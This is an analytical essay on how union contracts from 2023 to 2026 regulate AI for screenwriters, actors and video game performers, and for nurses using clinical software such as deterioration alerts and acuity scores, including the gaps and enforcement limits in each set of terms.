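Rules that do not mention AI give television series more protection. According to WGA East's *2023 MBA Contract Changes FAQ* (2023), a company that orders a season must convene a writers' room, the group that plans and writes a series together, unless it hires a single writer for all the episodes. The room needs at least three writers for up to six episodes, five for seven to twelve, and six for a longer season. Each required writer is guaranteed 20 weeks' work, or the full length of the room if that is shorter.

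The guild had proposed a minimum that would have required eight writers for a ten-episode season, but it settled for five. The studios had called the idea a "hiring quota" that would force them to employ writers "whether they're needed for the creative process or not". Because the minimum applies regardless of need, a studio cannot cut a required room from five writers to two on the grounds that software has done most of the work.

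A company that ordered a covered series and hired no writers would therefore break the contract, however an arbitrator interpreted Article 72. But it could comply by hiring one writer. The exemption for a sole writer or writing team was meant for shows with a single voice, and it doesn't limit the use of AI. If the company consents to AI use, one person might supply ten episodes that would otherwise have needed a room of five writers. This will be feasible more often as the software gets better at drafting.

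The rules have other gaps. They exempt series made for free, ad-supported streaming services, and they do not apply to feature films, where a script without a writer is most plausible. Much like the old crewing rules on the docks, they also require employers to hire writers but do not specify how much of the script those writers must write.

Many series filmed in the United States or Canada must also employ two writers, besides the head writer, after the writers' room closes, for up to 20 weeks of production. From January 2027, the 2026 contract extends this to shows whose writers' room overlaps with filming by up to three weeks. A writer on set can rework a scene when an actor or a location changes, so the rule keeps people involved at a stage when a studio might otherwise ask a chatbot for new lines.

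### The 2026 renewal and the new notice of training licences

The first Article 72 was due to expire on May 1, 2026. The guild renewed it without a strike for a term from May 2, 2026 to May 1, 2030. WGA (2026) announced on April 24 that members had ratified the contract by 4,282 votes to 456 (90.38% in favor).

The main issue this time was the writers' health fund, which was running short, rather than AI. The companies agreed to a projected $280 million in new contributions, and in return the guild accepted a four-year contract. The vote shows that members wanted the package, but not how many thought the AI terms were adequate.

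The only change to Article 72 is in paragraph G. The memorandum of agreement, WGA (2026), keeps the twice-yearly meetings and adds a duty for companies to give the guild written notice of some licences to train AI. The duty applies only if a company licenses literary material to a "non-affiliated third party", the licence provides for payment to the company, and the purpose is to train a "public-facing commercially available" generative system that creates new outputs.

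The guild may then ask for a meeting to discuss the licence, "including remuneration, if any". The company must attend, but it does not have to pay writers or change the deal. The duty arises when the company "grants" the licence, and the company does not have to warn the guild beforehand, so the model may already be in training when the two sides meet.

| What happens to the scripts | Why the guild may get no notice |
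|---|---|
| A studio trains its own model | There is no outside licensee |
| A studio licenses them to a sister company | The licensee is affiliated |
| A studio lets an AI company use them for free | The studio receives no payment |
| A vendor trains a private model for one studio | The system is not public-facing |
| A vendor trains software that only sorts or scores scripts | The system may not create new outputs |
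| An AI company copies them without permission | There is no licence |

The exception for affiliates could become the largest. Amazon builds AI models and owns a studio that signed the contract. Amazon could train a public model on that studio's scripts without triggering the notice requirement.

In September 2024, Lionsgate announced that Runway, an AI video company, would train a custom model for the studio's own use on its film and television library. Such a deal would probably need no notice today under the exception for private systems, because the public could not use the model.

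It is also unclear whether the notice requirement covers finished films. The WGA's summary of the contract includes licences for "the produced projects based on those scripts", but Paragraph G names only literary material. A company that licensed a film but not its screenplay could argue that it owed no notice. The guild could reply that the film contains the script's dialogue and story, which the model would learn from.

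If a company fails to give a required notice, the guild can presumably file a grievance, because the same memorandum expressly excludes another new notice, to film producers, from arbitration but not this one. But paragraph G sets no penalty, and an arbitrator would struggle to set damages for a missed meeting.

Paragraph G gives the guild no right to reopen the AI terms before 2030. If the contract then expires without a successor, at least the pay rules should be fairly safe, because wages are a mandatory subject of bargaining.

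### Enforcement, critics and defenders

Little public evidence shows how the terms have worked. WGA's *Artificial Intelligence*, a page for members updated on November 13, 2026, lists letters, bills and court briefs that the guild has supported. It mentions no grievance over Article 72, no disclosure of an AI draft and no notice of a training licence. But the page is not a record of cases, and companies can require confidentiality when they discuss AI with the guild, so outsiders might never hear of a case. The absence of public disputes could mean that studios comply, that they rarely give writers AI drafts, or that writers do not recognise the drafts as AI-written.

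The guild relies on members to report AI use. It asks anyone who has received AI material, or a request to use AI, to contact its staff, and it has appointed an advisory committee of writers to collect such accounts. Article 72 also expressly preserves the guild's legal right to request information it needs to enforce the article. The guild could use this right to ask a studio where a draft came from, but someone would first have to suspect that AI was involved.

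The guild has dealt with AI training mostly outside the contract. In December 2024 it wrote to the heads of seven companies, including Disney and Netflix, to demand that they stop AI firms from taking writers' work. *Guild Stays on Top of AI Developments*, an article in the guild's magazine Written By, repeated the point and urged studios to "come off the sidelines". In October 2026 the guild supported The New York Times in its lawsuit against Microsoft and OpenAI. These efforts address the unlicensed copying of scripts, which paragraph G does not cover.

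Some of the earliest doubts about the deal came from the employers' side. LRI Online's *AI And The End Of The WGA Strike* (2023), published by a consultancy that advises management, argued that the language protects studios as much as writers and was not necessarily a union achievement. The consultancy has an interest in making strikes look futile, but the text does protect studios, which kept the right to use AI, to refuse a writer's use of it and to contest any claim over training. Its doubt about the union's achievement is less convincing, because the studios offered annual meetings in May and agreed to binding rules on fees in September.

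*Hollywood Unions Take Different Approaches to AI Protections* (2023), in a Harvard law journal, is more favourable, but says only that the protections "assuage some key fears" of the guild. They best address the fear that a studio would use a machine's draft and pay a writer less to rewrite it. They do much less about the fear that studios would need fewer writers.

Tom Davenport, a professor of information technology at Babson College, was more optimistic. He told Fortune (2023) that the deal "pretty much insures" that any use of AI will involve "humans working alongside AI", and he hoped other creative industries would copy it. He is right about most television series, where the staffing rules require at least one writer. For a film, Article 72 sets the pay for a writer who works on an AI draft, but the studio decides whether to hire one.

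## Performers, 2023 to 2026: consent for copies, and a test for artificial actors

A studio can film an AI-written script without asking the screenwriters' union, but it must notify the actors' union before using an AI-generated actor to play a human being, and must explain what the artificial actor would add. The actors' union, the Screen Actors Guild-American Federation of Television and Radio Artists (SAG-AFTRA), whose members work in film, television, video games and broadcasting, won this notice requirement in 2026. Its 2023 contract dealt mainly with digital replicas, which are AI-made copies of a particular performer's voice or likeness.

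### Permission to copy an actor

The union struck against the film and television studios from July to November 2023. During the strike, the AMPTP publicly agreed that using a performer's likeness to generate a new performance "requires consent and compensation". The contract set detailed rules for applying that principle.

SAG-AFTRA's *2023 Memorandum of Agreement* (2023) defines two main kinds of replica. A producer makes an employment-based replica while the actor is working on its film, with her physical participation, typically in a scan. The producer can then use the replica to show her in scenes she never performed. An independently created replica copies a recognisable actor whom the producer has not hired for the part, such as a star reconstructed from old films. Similar but separate rules cover extras, whom the contract calls background actors.

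A producer must give an actor 48 hours' notice of a scan, or tell her when it hires her if that is less than 48 hours before the scan. She must consent in writing, and if the consent is part of her employment contract, she must sign or initial it separately. Her consent to the replica's use must include "a reasonably specific description of the intended use". A statement that the replica will fall from a bridge in the final chase would presumably be specific enough, but permission for anything the story requires probably would not. These terms give her no right to approve the finished scene.

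A producer does not always need an actor's consent. It may alter footage that stays "substantially as scripted, performed and/or recorded", and may make ordinary edits to things like timing, clothing and sound. It may also use an independently created replica without permission where the First Amendment protects the use, which might include satire or a biographical film. An actor's consent remains valid after her death unless she limited it. If she never consented, whoever holds her rights decides, or the union does if nobody can find that person.

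An actor has the least freedom to refuse when she is being hired. Unlike the film crews' rule, the memorandum does not stop producers from making consent to a scan a condition of employment, so an unknown actor who refuses may lose the part. The rule is stricter for using the copy in other films. The producer must normally wait to ask for that consent until after the hiring stage, when the first job no longer depends on her answer, but can ask at the start for a named group of films, such as a trilogy.

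### Pay for days the actor did not work

Suppose a producer hires an actor for one day at $1,500 and scans her the same day. The producer later puts her replica into new scenes that would have taken her four more days to shoot. Under the contract, the producer must pay for those days at her own daily rate or the union minimum, whichever is higher, so it owes her another $6,000. She receives a total of $7,500, and the replica's days also count toward her residuals. If the scan had needed a separate day, she would normally have earned another $1,500.

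The producer decides how many days to count, using objective criteria to make a good-faith estimate. If it counts two days instead of four, the actor gets $3,000 and has to dispute the estimate to get more. The estimate also leaves out overtime and the idle days between shooting days, for which a live actor must sometimes be paid. A replica can therefore cost less in wages than the actor would have, even before any savings on sets or travel.

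In some cases the actor gets nothing extra. In the memorandum's example, a television actor's fee already covers more days than she works. If she works three days and her replica does the equivalent of another three, the producer owes nothing more. The producer also owes nothing for digitally moving her from the front seat of a car to the back in a scene she performed. Well-paid film actors who work for a flat fee don't get these payments either.

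This pay rule removes much of the wage saving from using a replica instead of the actor for days of work, but it doesn't require anyone to act in those scenes. If the producer never asked for consent, the actor or union can take the claim to arbitration, but the contract limits the remedy to money, so an arbitrator could not order the producer to cut the scene.

Extras have one firmer protection, a headcount rule like the minimum gang size on the docks. The union contract covers extras up to a maximum number for each scene, and a producer may not use replicas instead of hiring the people needed to reach that number. The rule does not prevent the producer from adding digital extras beyond that number, and it does not apply to "tiling", in which an editor repeats footage of a small group to make a large one.

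### A year-long strike over video games

Video game performers work under a separate contract, the Interactive Media Agreement. They struck in July 2024 after agreeing with the game companies on most subjects but not on AI. Games raised problems that the film contract had not settled. A game can generate new lines for as long as people play it, and many performers supply only movement, which the companies could treat as data. The film memorandum excludes people who provide basic motion capture but covers those whose acting drives a digital character.

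SAG-AFTRA members ratified a new Interactive Media Agreement in July 2025, titled the 2022-2028 Memorandum of Agreement. It requires consent and disclosure for replicas and sets minimum pay for their use, with a much higher minimum when a replica generates speech live during play. Companies must also report how they have used a replica, so that performers can check their pay. During a strike, performers can suspend their consent to new material. *Inside the New SAG-AFTRA Interactive Media Agreement*, on the law-firm blog Technology Law, identifies AI as the notable change in the agreement.

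Consent protects the person being copied, but it does not help another actor who would otherwise have had the job. That problem arose during the strike, when the game *Fortnite* introduced an AI-generated voice for Darth Vader. The voice imitated James Earl Jones, who had died in 2024 and whose family had agreed to its use. On May 19, 2025, the union filed a charge with the Labor Board against Llama Productions, a subsidiary of the game's owner, Epic Games. The Associated Press's *SAG-AFTRA files unfair labor practice charge over use of AI* reports the union's allegation that the company had replaced actors' work without notice or bargaining. Proskauer's *SAG-AFTRA Strikes Back* (2025) treats the dispute as one over notice and bargaining rather than the technology. The union relied on the general duty to bargain because the Jones family's consent could not settle what the company owed to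 performers who had previously voiced the character.

### The 2026 contract closes gaps in the replica rules

The union opened talks on the next film and television contract in February 2026 instead of June and reached a deal on May 2 without a strike. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval* reports that 91.42% of voters approved it on a turnout of 19.25%. About 18% of eligible members voted yes and fewer than 2% voted no, which suggests little organised opposition but is weak evidence of enthusiasm. The contract runs from July 1, 2026 to June 30, 2030. SAG-AFTRA's *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension* (2026) explains that the studios proposed the fourth year for stability. The extra year also means the union is bound by the contract's AI wording for a year longer than usual.

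Many of the new AI terms fix problems in the 2023 terms. The table draws on the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026), a summary of the main terms written for actors' agents.

| Gap in the 2023 terms | Rule in the 2026 contract |
|---|---|
| A replica made from film footage, without a scan, might escape the employment-based rules | The same rules apply with or without a scan |
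| A studio could argue that a change was "as scripted" by pointing to a later script | Only a script the actor had by the last day she performed the scene counts |
| Independently created replicas had no minimum fee | The studio owes at least the minimum for an actor hired by the day, plus residuals where a live performance would earn them |
| A studio could use a replica to dub an actor into another language without asking | The actor must consent, for films that begin shooting from July 1, 2027 |
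| A studio could transfer a replica to a company outside the contract | The studio stays responsible unless the union approves the buyer's finances and the buyer accepts the replica rules |
| A studio could use replicas to keep filming during a strike | The studio may not do so if the use needs consent and the actor could refuse to work |

Producers must now have an "articulable business reason" for seeking an actor's consent to a scan. They don't have to volunteer the reason when they hire the actor, so she may have to ask for it and risk seeming difficult. The studios also agreed to give the same notice of AI training licences that they had given the writers.

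The strike rule protects the union's main source of bargaining power. Without it, a studio with scans of its whole cast could finish a series while the actors picketed. But strikes usually begin after a contract expires, so the rule will be useful only if it survives expiry, as terms on working conditions normally do until talks reach an impasse. The rule also covers only replicas, so a studio could still use artificial actors that copy nobody to continue production during a strike.

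### From a proposed tax to a test of value

The 2023 contract called artificial actors synthetic performers, and the 2026 contract calls them synthetics. A synthetic is a character made with generative AI that looks like a human performer but is not recognisable as any particular person. No living person voices it, and the producer has hired nobody for the role. The 2023 terms required a producer who used one in place of an actor to notify the union and bargain over "appropriate consideration, if any", but did not require the producer to justify the choice.

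A producer needed an actor's consent if it typed her name and a facial feature, such as her eyes, into an AI system and the resulting face had that feature in recognisable form. The rule depended on the prompt, so a producer needed nobody's permission for a face that a model had blended from thousands of training images.

In March 2026, Bloomberg Law's *Actors Union Pushes for Tax On AI Film Characters to Curb Use* reported that the union wanted any production using a synthetic performer to pay into a fund the amount it would have paid a union member for the role. People in the industry called this the "Tilly Tax", after the AI-generated character Tilly Norwood. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections* reported that two studio sources considered the idea a nonstarter because the studios' use of synthetic performers was still hypothetical.

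The studios instead accepted a procedure that starts when a producer wants to use a synthetic in a human role that a person would otherwise play. Aliens and talking animals do not count as human roles, and the definition also excludes a generated character with a human voice actor. A studio could therefore hire a voice actor and generate the face and body without starting the procedure, and the union would lose an on-camera job while keeping the voice job.

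Once the clause applies, the producer must notify the union and show that the synthetic brings "significant additional value" to the film compared with both a live actor and a digital replica. The two sides then bargain for about 26 days, according to America's Work Force Union Podcast's *SAG-AFTRA's Crabtree-Ireland on AI Protections and Pension Merger*, an interview with Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's executive director and chief negotiator. They might agree on a payment, on a replica of a union member, or on dropping the idea.

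If they do not agree, the producer can go ahead, and the union can take the dispute to arbitration. The arbitrator decides whether the producer broke the agreement and how much it owes. The award "will not necessarily be limited to" what a live actor would have earned. Crabtree-Ireland describes the damages as potentially unlimited, which is stronger than the summary's wording. The contract removes one possible cap on damages, but an arbitrator could still award only the actor's lost pay. The summary does not list any power to stop a production or recast a role, and the 2023 clause on synthetics expressly limited the remedy to money.

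### Promises and intentions

Some of the studios' commitments on synthetics are duties, while others read as descriptions of their plans.

| Commitment in the summary | How binding it looks |
|---|---|
| A principle "strongly favoring human performances" | A principle, with nothing to measure |
| Human performers "will continue to perform" work under the contract | A promise without a number, so a studio could keep it while hiring far fewer people |
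| Producers "do not intend" to use a synthetic in a human role without significant additional value | A statement of intent, but the union can seek damages if a producer violates it |
| A "strict notice and bargaining schedule" | A binding procedure, and the easiest breach to prove |

TheWrap reports that the studios agreed to use union performers "overwhelmingly", which still does not set a number.

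The third commitment contains the test, and TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reveals Details of 4-Year Agreement With Studios, Including Merged Pension Plan* places it in a memorandum of understanding. Because the commitment is worded as an intention, a studio could argue that it sincerely held that intention in May 2026 and later changed its mind. The union would answer that the parties attached damages to a violation of "any of the foregoing", which makes sense only if the intention binds the studios. The union's argument is stronger, since an arbitrator would hesitate to read a remedy as applying to nothing. But a plain promise not to use synthetics without significant additional value, which the studios did not sign, would have avoided the dispute.

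The two sides also describe the result differently. Crabtree-Ireland calls the terms "stringent rules" that will keep synthetics an exception. Jackson Lewis' *AI Stays at Center Stage at Entertainment Industry Collective Bargaining Talks*, written for employers, describes a bargaining process for when a producer wants to use one. On the wording alone, the employers' description is safer, because the clause requires notice and talks and allows for damages but leaves the casting decision to the studio.

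### Can doubt and delay deter a studio?

The contract does not define "significant additional value", which Crabtree-Ireland treats as an advantage. He told TheWrap that a studio that uses a synthetic risks losing in arbitration, and "that uncertainty is itself a deterrent". He also expects the whole process to take about a month, which a production would have to fit around its bookings for sets and crew.

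Suppose a supporting actor would earn $40,000, and using a synthetic performer instead would save the studio $150,000 in wages, travel and shooting time. Under the proposed tax, the studio would have paid $40,000 and still saved $110,000. Under the 2026 clause, suppose the studio expects a 50% chance of losing in arbitration. If the award were only the actor's pay, the expected cost would be $20,000, so the clause would deter less than the tax. The award would have to reach $300,000, or seven and a half times her pay, for the expected cost to equal the saving. Legal fees and bad publicity would somewhat reduce the award needed. The clause could therefore be much stronger than the tax or weaker, depending on how arbitrators set damages.

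Uncertainty is also likely to fade after the first few awards, as studios learn more about which arguments work and what losing costs. Delay will mainly deter producers who haven't planned ahead, such as one who loses an actor in the middle of a shoot and can't easily wait 26 days. A studio that plans a synthetic character from the start can notify the union months before filming.

Arbitrators will have to decide whether saving money counts as value. The value must be brought "to the motion picture", which suggests something the audience can see. A studio might argue that the savings paid for better effects, or that the film would not exist without them. If arbitrators accept that argument, the test will become easier to pass as synthetics get cheaper.

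The comparison with replicas is a stricter limit. Producers usually justify a synthetic by citing a stunt that would be dangerous or impossible for a person. Crabtree-Ireland says the union would ask why a replica of a union member could not do it, since replicas and synthetics have nearly the same capabilities. If he is right, a synthetic will seldom add much that a replica could not. But the contract allows digital replication to count as human performance for this purpose, so a studio could satisfy the union by replacing the synthetic with a replica. An actor would then give consent and get paid but might never perform the scene, so the test protects actors' claim to be paid for AI performances better than it protects acting.

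### Why the union did not win a ban

The studios' main objection was that it was too soon to write terms. Canadian employers have made the same argument, and it had contributed to the breakdown over AI in 2023. It was a weak argument against the tax, which would have cost the studios nothing if they never used synthetic performers. The studios also feared losing business to AI companies with no union contract. Ivy Kagen Bierman, an entertainment lawyer at Loeb & Loeb, saw an advantage in bargaining over real projects as they arise, because the results could give the next contract something more concrete to build on.

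*SAG-AFTRA's AI Deal Closes Key Loopholes in Hollywood Actor Protections* (Welk) describes the deal's critics as a contingent of actors who would accept nothing short of an outright ban on AI and synthetic performers. The far-left World Socialist Web Site's *Why the Hollywood unions actually “didn’t put up a fight” this year* (2026) called the actors' and writers' contracts a "coordinated betrayal" by union officials. The practical case for a ban is that it would be simpler to enforce, because the union would need to prove only that a synthetic had appeared in a human role, not argue about value. A ban would also leave studios less able to treat damages as a cost of production.

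Crabtree-Ireland replies that the union could not enforce a ban against AI companies outside its reach. That is true, but it could still enforce a ban against the studios that signed it, as it enforces its other terms. His argument about competition is better. If outsiders could make films with synthetics much more cheaply, a ban might move the work to them, and the studios would probably have demanded a great deal to accept that risk. The union settled without asking members to strike for a ban, so it is unknown whether they would have.

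No arbitration under the new clause appears to have become public by early December 2026, when the clause had been in force for only five months. Studios may be avoiding synthetics because of the clause, they may have had little wish to use them yet, or they could be settling cases privately during the bargaining period. The union has also extended AI terms to other work. Lang (2026), in *SAG-AFTRA TV Animation Deal Boosts Wages, AI Protections*, reported expanded protections for voice actors in television animation, and Ray (2026), in *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New 4-Year TV Animation Contracts*, reported in late October that members had approved the contracts.

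### Tilly Norwood and producers who never signed

Eline van der Velden, a Dutch actress and producer, introduced the AI character Tilly Norwood in July 2025. Her London company, Particle6, had gone through about 2,000 versions of the character, according to CBS News' *AI actor Tilly Norwood set to star in first feature film*. That September, van der Velden suggested that an agency might soon sign Norwood. SAG-AFTRA responded that studios bound by its contract could not use synthetic performers without giving notice and bargaining, as TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Refutes the Idea of ‘AI Actors’ Like Tilly Norwood* reported. The union also argued that Norwood was not an actor but a character trained on professional performers' work without permission or payment.

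On July 6, 2026, Particle6 announced that Norwood would star in a feature film, *Misaligned*. The film had not yet been released on September 30, when Norwood's makers promoted it in NBC News' *AI-generated actress on film debut and Hollywood backlash* (2026). *AI actor Tilly Norwood set for debut amid controversy* (Pierrepont, 2026) describes the character as an AI with "no real body" and no childhood. This would be an awkward first case for the union even if Particle6 had signed the contract, because the company could say that an artificial being is not a human role and so the clause does not apply. Crabtree-Ireland himself has said that a producer might want to use a synthetic to play a synthetic character.

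In CBS News' *Tilly Norwood's creator insists the AI actor is creating Hollywood jobs*, Van der Velden says that her small team has grown sixfold since she turned to AI, and that the new staff include actors. One company's growth cannot show what would happen to employment if large studios also turned to AI. Her example does show how the union contract's definition of a synthetic might matter, because a character voiced by a hired actor would not count as one.

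A producer that has not signed the union contract owes the union no notice and faces no arbitration, whatever role the synthetic plays. The union can try to make such a film harder to cast or sell, and its members can refuse to work with agencies that represent artificial actors, as some well-known performers have urged, but these are not contractual remedies. Pierrepont suggests that synthetics may appeal most to makers of low-budget films, advertisements and short videos, because an actor's fee and travel are a larger share of their costs. Many small producers work without union contracts, so synthetics may spread first where the test does not apply.

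Performers on those productions also lack the replica rules. Crabtree-Ireland urged non-union actors to be careful about signing away AI rights, because companies are hurrying to acquire those rights. A union actor's consent to a replica for one film does not normally extend to the next, but a non-union actor may sign one form that covers every future use. Her only protections are those in the form or the law.

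## Hospitals, 2023 to 2026: nurses' judgment against clinical AI

Nurses bargain over who decides when a nurse disagrees with software about a patient, while the film and television unions bargained mostly over who gets paid when software does creative work. Since 2024, nurses at HCA Healthcare, Kaiser Permanente, the University of California and hospitals in New York and Pennsylvania have won contract terms on AI, most of which protect a nurse's clinical judgment in general language. The Kaiser agreement, which covers more than 61,000 people in many health care jobs, gives its unions a seat on a national committee but no power to stop a system.

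### Alerts, scores, notes and cameras

Patient-risk alert software reads vital signs, test results and notes as staff enter them. It estimates the chance that a patient will soon deteriorate or is developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and notifies a nurse or doctor when the risk passes a threshold. The software has the lowest degree of autonomy because a person takes the next step, but an alert works as an order if hospital rules require a nurse to draw blood whenever it appears.

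An acuity score estimates how much nursing a patient needs. A staffing office adds up the scores on a ward to work out how many nurses to schedule for the next shift. Nobody who has seen the patients needs to approve the total unless the hospital requires it. Acuity software can therefore operate with more autonomy than an alert, even though it isn't used to decide treatment.

Other software drafts notes from a recorded conversation or writes care plans and the handoff report for the next shift, which a nurse is supposed to check before relying on. Remote monitoring uses cameras and sensors to watch for falls or other trouble, often with a nurse in another building who covers many rooms at once and steps in when needed.

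### The nurses' objection, and a survey of 2,300

National Nurses United, the largest American union of registered nurses, opposes much of this software on principle. "Patient care requires — and will always require — nurses," it tells members in *A.I.'s impact on nursing and health care*, and it argues that decisions about acuity, treatment and staffing levels require a nurse's assessment. It also objects that automated notes miss important details. Its article *Risky Business* says AI has shown bias against Black, Indigenous and other patients because its training data reflect past prejudice. The union's California affiliate, the California Nurses Association, demands that workers and unions be "empowered to decide whether and how AI is deployed in the workplace", according to Healthcare IT News' *Nurses have a deep distrust of AI*.

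To support its case, National Nurses United surveyed more than 2,300 registered nurses and members between January 18 and March 4, 2024, according to Advisory Board (2024). Sixty percent did not trust their employer to put patient safety first when introducing AI. Half worked for employers that calculated acuity from electronic records, and 69% of that half (roughly 800 nurses, or about a third of all respondents) found that the scores differed from their own assessments. Healthcare Brew also reports that 48% said automated reports did not match their assessments, and 29% could not override the AI with their own judgment. In a press release after the survey, the union's Deborah Burger called for an "immediate pause" on AI in health care.

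These figures are poor estimates for American nurses as a whole, because the respondents were not a random sample and the union that recruited them was campaigning against the tools. A difference between a nurse's judgment and a system's score also doesn't show which was right, or whether the difference was large enough to matter. The figure on overrides is more useful, because nurses know at first hand whether the system lets them change an entry. In a 2026 survey by the website Nurse.org, *Nurses Are Being Asked to Use AI Tools They Don't Trust*, 53% of nurses who used AI trusted it for patient care, compared with 12% of those who didn't use it. Using AI may build trust, or nurses who already trust it may be more willing to use it.

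One of the union's objections is that acuity software can count only what nurses have already entered in the record. On a bad shift, nurses look after patients first and write their notes later, so the score can be too low just when the ward needs more help. If the hospital then sends fewer nurses, the notes fall further behind.

### Why hospitals want the tools

Hospitals are turning to AI because they have too few nurses, sicker patients and a great deal of paperwork, according to McKinsey's *Ushering in the next era of frontline nursing with AI*. The consultancy surveyed more than 500 American nurses, and nearly 65% were using more AI tools than a year earlier. It concludes that hospitals have so far added AI without changing most of the work. HCA, one of the country's largest employers of nurses, told Becker's Hospital Review that it develops its AI tools with doctors and nurses to improve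 workflows and cut administrative work.

The best argument for the tools, and against pausing all of them, is that some appear to save lives. Kaiser's hospitals in Northern California use an alert called the Advance Alert Monitor, which estimates every hour whether a patient is likely to deteriorate in the next 12. Nurses in a remote centre review the alerts and call the hospital's emergency team only if they see a reason to. *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar et al., 2020) evaluated the system as 19 hospitals adopted it one after another. Among patients whose condition reached the alert threshold, the risk of death within 30 days was 16% lower, after adjustment, where the system was running. The hospitals were not randomised, so other improvements may explain part of the difference.

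Kaiser also paid nurses to screen the alerts and gave hospital staff a procedure for responding, so the result is evidence for the software and the nurses together.

### Kaiser: a right to intervene, "as appropriate"

The Alliance of Health Care Unions bargains for nurses, technicians, service staff and other workers at Kaiser, a non-profit insurer and hospital group. The two sides have had a formal partnership since 1997. In 2025 they set up a group of 17 union and 17 management representatives to write terms on AI, and researchers sat in on the talks. *Negotiating to Work in Partnership on AI* (Kochan, Kelly and Minster, 2026) gives an unusually close account of how such a clause is negotiated. The researchers were sympathetic to the project. Kochan had presented his own framework for worker involvement to both sides before the talks, and both could comment on a draft of the report. Management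 kept the researchers out of its private meetings.

The group argued over the word "override". Management's representatives pointed out that the law already requires licensed staff to make clinical decisions and holds them accountable, and implied that this was enough to protect human authority. Union representatives asked what would protect staff without a professional licence, such as medical assistants and schedulers, who may also know that a recommendation is wrong.

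*AI and Technology* (2025), which Kaiser Permanente and the Alliance of Health Care Unions agreed to on August 22, 2025, requires AI to complement clinical judgment and "professional practice", a phrase included to cover staff outside clinical jobs. It also calls for human evaluation and "the ability to intervene, as appropriate". An ability to intervene is weaker than a right to approve, and "as appropriate" leaves open when a person may intervene and who decides. A nurse could use the sentence to contest a system that she had no way to correct, but it would not clearly protect her if her manager thought her correction was a mistake. Kochan and colleagues conclude that the agreement's opening part "does not establish clear, enforceable guidelines or guardrails".

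The text has no rule on acuity scores or staffing by software, which leaves staffing to the local contracts. It does require Kaiser to tell the union, "per local practice", about new AI that monitors productivity or performance. A dispute over that notice goes through the local contract's procedure.

A task force of five union and five management members handles national projects, defined as those affecting at least two of Kaiser's regional markets. It can discuss systems before Kaiser adopts them, call in experts and recommend changes. It cannot reject a system, and one of its expected outcomes is the "accelerated" implementation of AI. The union members wanted a say from "inception", when Kaiser first defines the problem it wants a system to solve. Management objected that ideas and pilot projects start in many places, so a promise to involve workers at inception would be hard to define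 and could produce many grievances. That is a reasonable drafting concern, but the looser wording gives workers less to enforce if Kaiser brings the union in late.

The union side also asked for an inventory of the AI Kaiser already used. Management replied that this might not be feasible in such a decentralised organisation. Without an inventory, the task force depends on executives to bring projects to it, and few of the managers in the bargaining group were responsible for choosing technology.

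Talks over pay then broke down. Alliance unions struck for five days in October 2025, and the largest of them struck again for four weeks early in 2026. Kaiser stopped bargaining nationally that February and settled with each local union. Kaiser's *Alliance unions ratify new contracts* (2026) reports that members ratified 52 agreements. The two sides kept the AI text and attached it to every local contract. OFNHP (2026), a Kaiser union in Oregon, told members that it could file grievances over national terms on pay and working conditions once they were in its local contract. Partnership structures went into a separate addendum, so it is less clear that a union could use a grievance to make the task force meet or to make Kaiser follow the task force's advice.

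The task force was due within 120 days of ratification, or around mid-August 2026. The largest Alliance union, which represents nurses and other clinicians, has contracts that run until September 30, 2029, according to its national parent, AFSCME.

### Allegheny General and the University of California

About 1,500 nurses and nurse practitioners at Allegheny General Hospital in Pittsburgh ratified a contract on October 26, 2026, eleven days after 99% of those voting had authorised a strike. Their union, SEIU Healthcare Pennsylvania, had made staffing the main issue in the talks. The contract includes the hospital's first agreement on AI, "to protect staffing ratios and nurses' clinical judgment" (Goldstein, 2026, *AGH nurses celebrate after approving three-year contract with staffing, salary increases*).

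A staffing ratio supports a nurse's judgment with a fixed number. Suppose a ward has 30 patients and the contract requires one nurse for every five, so the hospital must provide six. If acuity software rates the patients as easy to care for and recommends five nurses, a clause that protects the ratio should stop the hospital from following the recommendation. Like the docks' crewing rules, the ratio is easy to check. But if the nurses think the patients are sick enough to need eight nurses, the ratio doesn't help them, and they have to rely on the vaguer protection for clinical judgment. The software can also still decide which nurse gets which patients.

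The University of California's contract with the California Nurses Association covers some 25,000 nurses. According to a National Nurses United press release, it guarantees nurses a "central role" in choosing, designing and validating new technology. These stages come earlier than those the Kaiser text covers. A hospital could still consult nurses throughout and then buy a system they had advised against, because a central role is not a veto. The contract also makes nurses' professional judgment a guide for "floating", or moving a nurse to another unit to fill a gap, which should limit how far managers can let software reassign staff. The University of California lists separate articles on new technology, staffing and a Professional Practice Committee, where nurses raise concerns about care.

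| | Kaiser and the Alliance | Allegheny General | University of California |
|---|---|---|---|
| May nurses overrule a system? | Staff can intervene "as appropriate" | Contract protects clinical judgment | Nurses help choose and validate systems |
| May staffing follow its score? | AI text sets no rule | Not if that breaks the staffing ratios | Nurses' judgment guides moves between units |
| Who sits on the committee? | Five union and five management members | Union's list of main terms includes no AI committee | Nurses have a "central role" in selection |
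| Can it stop a deployment? | No, it makes recommendations | No such power in the union's list | A "central role" does not amount to a veto |
| When do the terms expire? | September 30, 2029, for the largest union | October 13, 2029 | January 2, 2030 |

The Allegheny General and University of California entries rely on the unions' own descriptions of what they won, and an arbitrator might read the contract terms more narrowly. A union that thinks either employer has broken the AI terms would normally file a grievance, but a nurse who disagrees with an alert has to decide what to do long before an arbitrator hears the case.

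A few hospital committees have a veto over staffing, though not over software. At Jefferson Einstein Philadelphia Hospital, under a three-year contract reported by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), a committee of nurses and nursing directors must agree to any plan to reduce staffing in a department. If the hospital bought acuity software and used it to justify cutting a ward's staffing, the nurses on the committee could refuse the cut without having to show that the software was faulty.

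### Partnership and picket lines

Kaiser bargains with some unions through its labor partnership, but the California Nurses Association, which represents its nurses in Northern California, never joined. Hundreds of nurses protested against AI outside Kaiser's San Francisco hospital on April 22, 2024, and nearly 100 people protested in Nashville five days later, partly over contract talks with HCA, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses call for pause on healthcare AI*. Becker's *Nurses secure AI protections from HCA* reports that by October, HCA nurses in six states had three-year contracts that give them a say in how the company introduces AI.

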